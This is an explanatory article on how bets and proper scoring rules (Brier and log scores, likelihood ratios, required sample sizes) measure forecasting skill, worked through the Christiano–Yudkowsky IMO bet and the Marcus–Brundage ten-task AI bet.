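# Bets as tests of AI forecasts: how sample size, duration and noise limit what they show

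## What a bet tests, and how forecasts are scored

In a bet on a forecast, two people who give different probabilities to the same future event agree that one will pay the other, depending on the outcome. People who disagree about artificial intelligence (AI), such as how fast systems will improve or how much harm they will do, often bet on it or enter their probabilities on a forecasting site that scores them. Onlookers tend to assume the winner is the better forecaster. An onlooker who knows which probabilities the two people gave and what happened can calculate how much the result should raise their trust in the winner.

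Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe two opposing intuitions. One is that nobody can ever tell whether 60% or 40% was the better guess for a politician's chance of re-election, since the election happens once and its true probability, if it has one, stays unknown. The other is that people who estimate probabilities more accurately will do better than less accurate competitors, as some sports bettors seem to. Aldous and Bruss treat these as the ends of a spectrum. A bet's position on it depends mostly on how many outcomes the bet covers and how far apart the two forecasts were.

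Bets about AI take four main forms. In a single yes/no wager, the parties bet on whether one event will happen by a given date. In a bundle of milestones, they list several such events, such as ten tasks that no AI system can yet do, and the money goes to whoever is right about an agreed number of them. In a set of scored probabilities, both people write down a probability for every question and compare their average scores at the end. In a bet on a trend, they forecast a quantity that someone measures repeatedly. For example, one person expects it to double every five months and the other every ten, and they settle the bet by checking whether a later measurement falls above or below a line drawn between the two forecasts.

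These forms preserve different amounts of information. A yes/no wager records one outcome and a rough idea of what each side believed. A bundle records several outcomes, but the payment often depends on a single combined result, so meeting seven milestones out of ten pays as much as meeting all ten. Scored probabilities record every forecast with its outcome. A trend bet records how far off each side was, but successive readings of one series depend heavily on each other, so twelve monthly readings provide much less information than twelve separate questions.

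### Odds and the break-even probability

Odds state how much each side risks. Aldous and Bruss give the example of a bettor who stakes $7 on a horse at 4-to-1 against. He gains $28 if the horse wins and loses his $7 if it does not. On average he neither gains nor loses if the horse's chance of winning equals

break-even probability = amount risked / (amount risked + possible gain) = 7 / (7 + 28) = 0.20.

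Many bookmakers instead quote decimal odds, the total returned for each unit staked, which is 5 in this case. The break-even probability is 1 divided by the decimal odds. In a university lecture, *Beliefs, Betting and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Whelan (2025) states that a bet is worth accepting if your own probability multiplied by the decimal odds is greater than 1.

Someone who backs the horse on these terms presumably thinks its chance is above 20%, and the person on the other side thinks it is below 20%. The bet doesn't show how far from 20% either estimate is; the backer may think the chance is 21% or 90%. If one friend believes 30% and another 20%, any price in between looks favourable to both. Aldous and Bruss have them bet at 25% and call this a gentleman's bet, because a less scrupulous bettor might misstate his probability to get a better price.

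People also tend to bet at even odds whatever they believe. In Econlib's *I'm sure that a Democrat will win in 2008*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why people who claim to be sure of something will not bet at 100:1. His favourite explanation was that having to stake money makes them admit how little they know. But he also allowed that nobody offers 100:1 if he can bargain for 1:1, that 1:1 is the obvious place to settle, and that many people think only an even bet is fair. Two people might therefore make an even-money bet whether they put the chance of an event at 51% and 49% or at 99% and 1%.

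Accepting a bet sets a lower bound on the bettor's probability only if he values money in proportion to its amount and has no other interest in the outcome. A person who risks $1 to gain $10 breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. The essay *money ≠ value* raises the possibility that the $10 is worth a hundred times as much to him as the $1, in which case he will take the bet at about 1%. A bet also need not reveal a belief if it offsets a risk the bettor already carries, as the blogger Noah Smith argued in reply to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had called a bet "a tax on bullshit." *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* reproduces Smith's reply. For example, a translator who doubts that AI will replace her may still bet that it will, because the bet would pay out when she lost her income.

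Refusals to bet are even harder to interpret. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) models two people who each have private information, and finds a gap between the prices at which they will buy and sell the same bet. A person may turn down odds that look good by his own estimate because the other side is so keen to offer them. The parties can avoid most of this guesswork by writing down their probabilities next to the terms of the bet.

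### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule converts a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Forecasting sites mostly use one of two. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and the site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, or log score. Write q for the stated probability of the event, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

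Brier score = (q − y)²

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened).

A lower score is better for both, although some authors reverse the signs. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance.

| | Anna (60%) | Ben (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.36 | 0.16 |
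| Log score if the event happens | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Log score if it does not | 1.32 | 0.74 |

Some sites use the natural logarithm instead of base 2, which multiplies every log score by 0.69 but doesn't change the ranking.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets his best expected score only by stating the probability he believes. If Anna believes 60% and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound bolder, it worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, she could expect 0.48 for an honest 60% and 0.40 for claiming to be certain, so exaggerating would improve her expected score.

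A prize for the best score restores the incentive to misreport. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the football prediction tournaments of his mathematics department at York. Players just behind the leader near the end have a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. When MacKay was leading with a few games to go, he protected his position by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. Two people betting on who will score better face the same temptation. MacKay recommends that everyone submit all forecasts in advance.

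Scores also answer part of the objection that nobody knows the true probability. If that probability is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast q is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the event is and is the same for everyone who forecasts it. When two people answer the same questions, the term cancels, so the difference between their expected scores is the difference between their squared errors. Aldous and Bruss conclude that a tournament can measure relative ability, up to chance variation, even though the true probabilities are never known. The term does not generally cancel if the two people answered different questions.

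The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose nine out of ten events happen, and that Anna gave each of them 99.9% while Ben gave each 65%. Anna's Brier scores add up to 1.00 and Ben's to 1.53, so she wins, since lower is better. Her log scores add up to 9.98 and his to 7.11, so he wins under that rule. The rankings differ because of the one event that didn't happen. It added almost 10 points to Anna's log score, which has no upper limit, while a single question can add at most 1 point to a Brier score. The parties should therefore agree on the rule before they start.

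### The likelihood ratio and the bit

Another advantage of the log score for judging a bet is that the difference between two forecasters' scores measures evidence. That difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. Anna gave the event a probability of 0.60 and Ben gave it 0.40, so the ratio is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 in Anna's favour if the event happens and 1.5 in Ben's if it does not. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the underlying principle the law of likelihood. As *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) states it, an observation supports whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

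A bit of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. A ratio of 1.5 is 0.58 bits, which is also the gap between 1.32 and 0.74 in the table. The match is no coincidence, since

log₂(0.60 / 0.40) = log₂ 0.60 − log₂ 0.40 = −0.74 + 1.32 = 0.58,

and the same step works for any two forecasts. One bit means that one forecaster gave twice as much probability to the outcome as the other, a reading that Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, counts among the log score's merits.

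The ratios from several independent questions multiply, and the bits add. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper made public long after his death, added up evidence in the same way but used a smaller unit, the deciban, which is about a third of a bit. In one of his examples, two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed therefore gives a ratio of 8/3 in favour of heart failure, or 4.3 decibans.

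The bystander can now work out how far to change his mind. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, starts from Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result.

Suppose the bystander thought Anna's probability and Ben's were equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the odds become 1.5 to 1 for Anna, and his confidence in her goes from 50% to 60%. If he had trusted Ben three times as much as Anna, he should still trust Ben twice as much after Ben loses. The same even-money bet with the same result gives a ratio of 1.04, or 0.06 bits, if the bettors believed 51% and 49%, but 99, or 6.6 bits, if they believed 99% and 1%.

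The ratio measures only how well one person forecast relative to the other. If Anna gave 2% to something that then happened and Ben gave it 1%, she gains one bit on him even though both were badly wrong.

A bettor's winnings measure the evidence for her forecast only if she divides her stake according to her own probabilities. Suppose Ben thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening. He sells a contract that pays $1 if it happens for 40 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 60 cents. Anna thinks the chance is 60%, so she spends 60 cents of a dollar on the first contract and 40 cents on the second. She ends with $1.50 if the event happens and $0.67 if it doesn't. Either way, her dollar is multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability she gave the outcome divided by the probability Ben gave it. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical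 and Scientific Communication*, calls this factor a betting score. If Anna had put the whole dollar on the event, she would have ended with $2.50 or nothing, and the $2.50 would have overstated the evidence for her forecast.

In a more extreme example from Shafer, one theory predicts a measurement around 0 and a rival predicts one around 1, both with a standard deviation of 10. The measurement is 30. A bet against the first theory, which pays if the result is above 16.5, returns twenty times the stake. But the likelihood ratio favors the second theory by only 1.34, because a result of 30 was very unlikely under either.

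### False verdicts, power and the 20:1 standard

A false verdict is a result in which the worse forecaster wins. If Anna's 60% is correct, there is still a 40% chance that the event won't happen, in which case anyone who trusts the winner of this bet will trust the wrong person. Even when two forecasters are equally good, one of them will win, according to an article for the Metaculus Journal on simulated forecasting contests. MacKay won his department's first tournament by 0.002 on the average Brier score. By his rule of thumb, a convincing margin was about 0.02, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

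To guard against such verdicts, observers can wait until the likelihood ratio reaches a threshold that everyone accepted beforehand. Under the 20:1 standard, a verdict counts as reliable only if the ratio reaches 20, or 4.32 bits. An observer who started at even odds is then about 95% confident in the favoured forecaster, while one who started at nine to one against that forecaster is 69% confident.

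According to Blume and Choi's *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), if one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities, the chance that the ratio reaches 20 in favour of the other is at most 1 in 20. To prove this, we can suppose that Anna is right and consider every possible result to which Ben gave at least twenty times the probability that Anna gave it. Ben's probabilities for these results add up to at most 1, so Anna's add up to at most 1/20. Because Anna is right, her total is the chance of getting one of these results. The limit holds even if somebody checks the ratio after every outcome and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

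This 5% is stricter than the 5% of an ordinary significance test, which a result passes if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in twenty. Shafer offers a formula that converts a result that just passes such a test into a ratio of about 3.5. He admits that the formula is arbitrary, but any reasonable one would give a ratio below 20:1.

The threshold of 20 is a convention. Dudbridge compares several published scales and finds that a ratio of 20 is "strong" on the scales of Harold Jeffreys and Steven Goodman but only "positive" on that of Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery. Richard Royall set thresholds of 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong. Dudbridge attributes the differences to the personal experience of the people who drew up the scales. Someone with little at stake could reasonably accept 8, while someone about to reorganise a research programme around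 the winner's views might want 100.

Under any such threshold, a bet can show that one side is better, that the other is, or that the evidence is too weak to decide. The bet between Anna and Ben always gives the third result, because its ratio is 1.5 whatever happens. It therefore has no statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Here, power is the chance that the ratio reaches 20 in favour of the better forecaster. Anna would need to win eight such bets in a row to reach that ratio.

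Bets on AI tend to miss the standard for three reasons. Most cover too few outcomes, often just one. Many are also too short. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years and someone who expects it to take thirty may predict nearly the same things for next year, so a bet that ends next year cannot show which of them is right. The third reason is noise. A faulty benchmark, a loosely worded condition or a mistaken judge can make the wrong side win, and a likelihood ratio that ignores this possibility will overstate the evidence.

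## How much one bet can show

The parties to a bet can calculate how much evidence it is likely to yield before they agree to it. They first write down both probabilities. For each possible outcome they work out how many bits it would add for one side. Then they average those bits, weighting each outcome by its true probability. Nobody knows the true probability, so they do the sum twice, once supposing that Anna's figure is right and once supposing that Ben's is. If Anna gives the event a probability a, Ben gives it b, and Anna is right, then

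expected evidence = a × log₂(a / b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

Swapping a and b gives the figure for Ben. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise, so the forecaster with the right probability gains on average, although he may lose any single bet.

If Anna's forecast of 60% is right and Ben's is 40%, she has a 60% chance of gaining 0.585 bits and a 40% chance of losing the same amount. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 0.585 = 0.117 bits. The 20:1 standard of 4.32 bits is about 37 times as much, so they would need about 37 independent bets like this one for the average total to reach it. The same calculation gives very different answers for other pairs of forecasts. All these pairs are symmetrical around 50%, so the figures are the same whoever is right.

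| Forecasts | Likelihood ratio for the winner | Expected evidence (bits) | Bets needed, on average, for 4.32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1.04 | 0.001 | about 3,700 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 0.12 | 37 |
| 75% and 25% | 3 | 0.79 | 6 |
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 2.54 | 2 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 6.50 | 1 |

The expected evidence from a bet grows much faster than the gap between the two forecasts. The gap between 90% and 10% is four times as wide as the gap between 60% and 40%, but the expected evidence is almost 22 times as large.

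### The limit on a single yes/no outcome

A single outcome can favor one forecaster over another by 20:1 only if the winner gave it at least twenty times the probability that the loser did. No probability is greater than 1, so the loser must have given it 5% or less. If Ben gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the ratio cannot go above 10:1, even if Anna was certain it would happen.

To reach the standard whichever way the event turns out, a single bet needs one person to put the event above 95% and the other to put it below 5%. The least extreme symmetrical pair that works is 95.2% and 4.8%. Many bets can reach the standard for only one side, or for neither. Suppose Anna gives an event a 50% chance and Ben gives it 2%. If it happens, the ratio is 25 in Anna's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is only 1.96 in Ben's favour, because Anna gave that result a 50% chance too.

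### Christiano against Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known bet between two people who write about AI risk has this lopsided form. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expected more abrupt change, looked for a disagreement that later events could resolve. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants attempt six very hard problems, and about one in twelve receives a gold medal (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

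The terms appear in a post by Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The event was that an AI built before the contest would reach gold, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put this below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would have earned him more credit if he won, and after emailing him decided to treat the forecast as exactly 16%. They were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits:

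if an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.131 bits to Christiano.

A bystander who trusted the two men equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to 52% for Christiano after four years without one. The expected evidence is smaller than either prize:

if Yudkowsky is right: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.050 bits

if Christiano is right: 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.041 bits.

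It would therefore take roughly 87 independent bets like this one to reach the 20:1 standard on average if Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, and 106 if Christiano's were. This single bet could not have reached 20:1 in Yudkowsky's favor because Christiano's 8% capped the ratio at 12.5:1, or 3.6 bits, even if Yudkowsky had been certain of a gold.

A commenter on the post gave 30%. Had Christiano bet against the commenter instead, a gold would have given 1.9 bits of evidence for the commenter, and no gold would have given 0.39 bits for Christiano. The expected evidence would have been 0.21 to 0.30 bits per bet, so 15 to 21 such bets would have given as much evidence as the 87 to 106 on the actual terms. Christiano knew the terms were lopsided and wrote that he would have preferred a position closer to 50%, with Yudkowsky holding the more contrarian view. The two had also searched for claims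 that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

Another commenter worked out how to express the bit in play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and a gold should leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano. Christiano therefore stakes 333, which would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. The commenter had Yudkowsky stake 37, at 9:1, which would leave Christiano with 1.08 times as much as Yudkowsky if no AI won. If they set the odds from 12%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, Yudkowsky stakes 45 and the ratio between their final balances matches the likelihood ratio exactly in both cases, at 2 after a gold and 1.095 without one.

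#### The 2025 result

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved the first five of that year's six IMO problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). IMO graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Many forecasters had not expected this result. Shortly before the contest, traders on the play-money site Manifold put the chance at 45% in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market later resolved to yes, and a comment under the original post says that Christiano confirmed the result, which earned Yudkowsky his bit.

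Neither system solved problem 6. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which was number 6 that year under his selection rule. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result less than clear-cut because he had mainly doubted that a machine could do the hardest problems. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate. If he had said 8%, Christiano would have recovered 0.06 of the one bit he lost. The gold may also have revealed little about AI progress, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues from the difficulty of the problems.

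#### Whether one bit was too much

Christiano at first explained the bit in terms of an observer who had given the two men equal weight. After a gold, the observer should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and after no gold should give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question, and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005, or about 0.07 and 0.007 bits.

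Christiano replied that anyone would get his factors by treating the two men as experts in a weighted mixture, or by having them bet their credibility on a market. He then gave reasons for a smaller change. Observers already had other evidence about both men, and it was not independent of this bet. Each man had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours, whereas observers wanted to know whose underlying model of AI was right. He agreed that the passage was unreasonable as a prescription and moved it to a footnote.

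The one-bit figure correctly compares the probabilities that Yudkowsky and Christiano stated. The dispute is about how closely those probabilities follow from their general views of AI. For a rough estimate, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the two views, carefully worked out, imply 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano, and a 90% chance that both imply 12%. On average, Yudkowsky's view then gives a 12.4% chance of a gold and Christiano's gives 11.6%. A gold would favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1.07, and no gold would favor Christiano's by a factor of 1.01, close to the commenter's factors. An observer who thinks the stated probabilities represent the views well would get a factor nearer to 2 after a gold.

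Christiano's later account on Manifold gives some support for discounting the bet's evidence. He had started below 4% and moved up to 8% in the same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without learning anything new about AI. Had he stayed at 4%, a gold would have given two bits of evidence in favor of Yudkowsky's 16%, rather than one. Christiano would have said 10% if the bet had let an AI attempt the 2025 problems at any time before the end of the year, and a gold would then have given 0.68 bits. However, he did not attribute his miss mainly to misjudging the problems. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

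An outcome can also change opinions about AI without showing much about which bettor forecasts better. Christiano said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so by his estimate the gold was one bit of evidence about whether such AI would arrive by 2040, as well as one bit about Yudkowsky. But he thought it would be only weak evidence on their deeper disagreements, such as whether progress is continuous in fields where many people are working.

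### Marcus against Brundage on ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author sceptical of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet that rests on a much wider disagreement. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if judges both men accept decide that AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If AI can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

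Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within a few hours. Others require professional skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases or writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must do at least one of those three even if it does everything else.

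Brundage risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. If he values the money in proportion to its amount, he thinks AI is at least that likely to succeed. Marcus's acceptance reveals almost nothing about his own estimate, because the terms favour anyone who puts AI's chance of success below 91%. Marcus and Brundage added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

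Both men also pledge to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities for the whole $22,000. If each would otherwise have given to a charity of his own choice, Brundage risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, and his break-even probability is still 91%. But he loses less than $20,000 if he thinks Marcus's charity is also worthwhile. If he values a dollar given to it as much as 90 cents given to his own choice, losing costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and winning gains him $200. His break-even probability is the same, but he has a tenth as much reason to be careful about accepting the odds.

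To estimate the evidence, a bystander needs a probability for the sceptical side. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* offers a stand-in from the bet's early days, when 54 forecasters gave Brundage 17%. Taking 91% for Brundage himself, the likelihood ratios are

if AI does eight or more: 0.91 / 0.17 = 5.3 for Brundage, or 2.4 bits

if AI does fewer than eight: 0.83 / 0.09 = 9.1 for the sceptic, or 3.2 bits.

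The expected evidence is 1.9 bits if Brundage is right and 2.2 bits if the sceptic is. This is about 40 to 55 times as much as in the Olympiad bet, and two or three independent bets of this kind would reach the 20:1 standard on average. The money does not explain any of the difference, because the same two probabilities would have given the same ratios if Marcus and Brundage had staked $2 and $20, or $2 million and $20 million. Large stakes can make people think harder about their forecasts, but if they disagree only mildly, the bet is still a weak test.

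Marcus's own probability may be far from 17%, and the verdict depends heavily on it.

| Marcus's probability that AI does eight or more | Likelihood ratio for Brundage if it does | Likelihood ratio for Marcus if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 17% | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 18 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 91 | 10.9 |

If Brundage's probability was 91%, a win for Marcus gives a ratio of at most 11:1, and a win for Brundage reaches 20:1 only if Marcus gave him less than about a 4.5% chance. A win for Marcus could reach 20:1 only if Brundage was more than 95% confident. If the announcement had included each man's own probability, readers would know which row of the table applies and whether the table needs a different figure for Brundage. The men could also have given a probability for each task. That would have provided more evidence than a single verdict, but less than ten independent questions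 would, because the tasks are likely to succeed or fail together.

In October 2026 the bet still has more than a year to run. Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025 provided a partial check. Taylor graded it correct in *2025 in AI predictions* and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. Two assessments from mid-2026 are loosely relevant to other tasks, though neither tested a task on the list. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a board-game benchmark on which AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience, an ability the video-game task also requires. *Hurtling through 2026* judged that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a high-quality original text adventure or visual novel. AI companies have released stronger models since these assessments.

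The Metaculus figure of 17% is too old to use as a current forecast, but it is better than a newer one for judging the bet, because the likelihood ratio uses the probabilities people held when they made the bet. A number Marcus published now would reflect almost two years of AI news that neither man had when they agreed the terms.

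## How many questions are needed to tell two forecasters apart

Most pairs of forecasters disagree too little for one bet to reach the 20:1 standard, so comparing them usually takes many questions. Suppose Anna and Ben each give probabilities for the same set of yes/no questions. If the questions are independent, meaning that knowing one outcome would not help predict another, they can calculate roughly how many they need. Outcomes in AI are often correlated, in which case they need more questions than this calculation gives.

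### The sample size for an ordinary test

Take one question with outcome y, to which Anna gives the probability p and Ben gives q. Ben's Brier score minus Anna's is

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2y).

A positive number favours Anna. If the event's true probability is r, then

mean difference = (q − p)(q + p − 2r)

standard deviation = 2|q − p| √(r(1 − r)).

The standard deviation measures how far luck typically moves the difference on a single question. Averaging over n independent questions doesn't change the mean, but it divides the standard deviation by √n. If Anna is better, her expected lead will therefore exceed the typical effect of luck once there are enough questions.

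Statisticians commonly plan for 80% power in a 5% two-sided test, which can find in favour of either forecaster. To achieve this, the mean difference has to be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × r(1 − r) / (m − r)²,

where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts and 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

The formula does not include the gap between the forecasts, q − p, because a wider gap increases the lead and the luck in the same proportion. The required number depends on how far the true probability is from the midpoint of the two forecasts. If Anna says 60%, Ben says 40% and Anna is right, they need 188 questions. If the true probability is 52%, they need about 4,900. If it is exactly 50%, each of them is wrong by 10 points and no number of questions will tell them apart.

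Two forecasters can be compared even if both are wrong. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The first forecaster is much closer to the true 50%, and 87 questions would usually be enough to show it.

The simplest case to tabulate compares a perfect forecaster with one whose forecasts are always off by the same amount, on events with a true probability of 50%.

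| Error of the worse forecaster | Average lead of the better one (Brier score) | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed. Using the log score barely changes the result, with the 10-point case then needing about 773 questions. Fewer questions are enough when the events are more predictable, because luck has less influence. If the true probability is 70% and the worse forecaster says 60%, 659 questions are needed. If the true probability is 90% and the worse forecaster says 80%, 282 are needed.

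MacKay asks how often the worse forecaster will be ahead in the 10-point case. The error worsens that forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves it by 0.1. After 100 questions, luck typically moves the average score by only 0.01, which equals the effect of the error, so the worse forecaster still leads about 16% of the time. The table lists his figures beside the chance that the ordinary test detects the difference.

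| Questions | Chance that the worse forecaster leads | Chance that the test detects the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 2% | 52% |
| 784 | 0.3% | 80% |

After 400 questions, the better forecaster is nearly always ahead, but about half the time the lead is small enough that luck could explain it. Someone who must choose between the two, and would lose little by choosing wrongly, can reasonably rely on whichever one is ahead long before the lead is too large to be luck.

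In a real contest nobody knows r, and the forecasts vary from question to question, but MacKay gives a limit that still holds. If δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two people's forecasts, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most δ/√n. Anna and Ben can calculate this limit before any question resolves. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1 and there are 100 questions, the limit is 0.01, and a lead of two standard deviations is at most 0.02. MacKay's rule of thumb for a convincing margin comes from this calculation, so the margin should change with the number of questions and how much the forecasts differ. With 25 questions and a typical difference of 0.2, the margin would be 0.08.

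### A simulation with varied questions

Nikos Bosse ran a simulation for Metaculus 1,000 times. In each run, his program drew a true probability between 0 and 1 at random for each of 1,000 questions, then drew an outcome for each question. One simulated forecaster always stated the true probability. Four others stated it with random errors, which were larger for each successive forecaster. Bosse compared their log scores with a paired t-test, a standard check on whether the average difference between two matched sets of numbers could be zero.

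He added the errors to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than to the probabilities. Moving a forecast from 50% to 55% changes the odds only from 1:1 to 11:9, while moving it from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. An error of a given size in log-odds therefore shifts a forecast near 50% by several points and one near 0% or 100% by very little. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the forecasts missed the true probabilities by 6.5 points on average.

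With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test showed a statistically significant advantage for the perfect forecaster less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

The simulation does not include a sample size for 80% power, but it can be approximated. Errors with standard deviation s worsen the average log score by about s²/12 in natural logarithms, and the score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about s/√6. Telling the perfect forecaster apart from the noisiest opponent therefore takes about 190 questions, and telling it apart from the opponent with half that noise takes about 750.

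Real contests have no perfect forecaster, so they take more questions to decide. If the two noisy forecasters compete against each other and their errors are independent, the less noisy one needs about 420 questions to show it is better. That is more than twice as many as the perfect forecaster needs against the same opponent, because the less noisy forecaster's own errors make the result depend more on luck.

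### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Anna and Ben don't have to fix the number of questions in advance. After each outcome they can update the likelihood ratio and stop when it reaches 20:1. Suppose Anna always says 50%, Ben always says 60%, and Anna is right. She gains log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.322 bits each time the event fails to happen and loses log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits each time it happens. Her average gain per question is

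0.5 × 0.322 − 0.5 × 0.263 = 0.0294 bits,

so she needs about 4.32 / 0.0294 = 147 questions on average to reach 20:1. If Ben were wrong by 5 points instead of 10, she would need about 600, and if he were wrong by 20 she would need about 34. The true averages are slightly higher, since the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

Contests would vary widely in length, with roughly half ending within 115 questions and one in ten running past 300. If contests also stop when the ratio reaches 20:1 for Ben, which happens in about one in 21, the average length falls to about 133 questions.

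The ordinary test needed 784 questions for the same two forecasters, mainly because it has to distinguish probabilities that are closer together. Anna and Ben would have equal average scores if the true probability were 55%, so a test for unequal scores has to distinguish 50% from 55%. The likelihood ratio compares 50% with 60%. This gap is twice as large, which cuts the requirement to roughly a quarter, or about 190 questions if the number is fixed in advance. The rest of the reduction comes from stopping early in contests where strong evidence arrives quickly.

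The saving depends on either Anna or Ben being right. If the true probability is 55%, neither is better, but the likelihood ratio will still eventually reach 20:1 for one of them. This takes about 220 questions on average, and each is about equally likely to win. The 1-in-20 limit on false verdicts does not cover this case, because it applies only when one forecaster has the right probabilities. People who disagree about AI are often both wrong, so they may prefer a test that compares average scores without assuming that anyone is right.

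### Checking the scores as they arrive

An ordinary test of average scores produces more false verdicts if people check the results before the end. Its 5% limit on false verdicts holds for one check, after a number of questions chosen beforehand. Suppose two equally good forecasters compare their scores after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, and stop as soon as the test shows a significant difference. A standard calculation gives them about a 19% chance of a false verdict. If they checked after every question and could continue forever, they would be certain to get one eventually. The lead drifts up and down by luck, and each additional check is another chance to find it large enough to pass the test.

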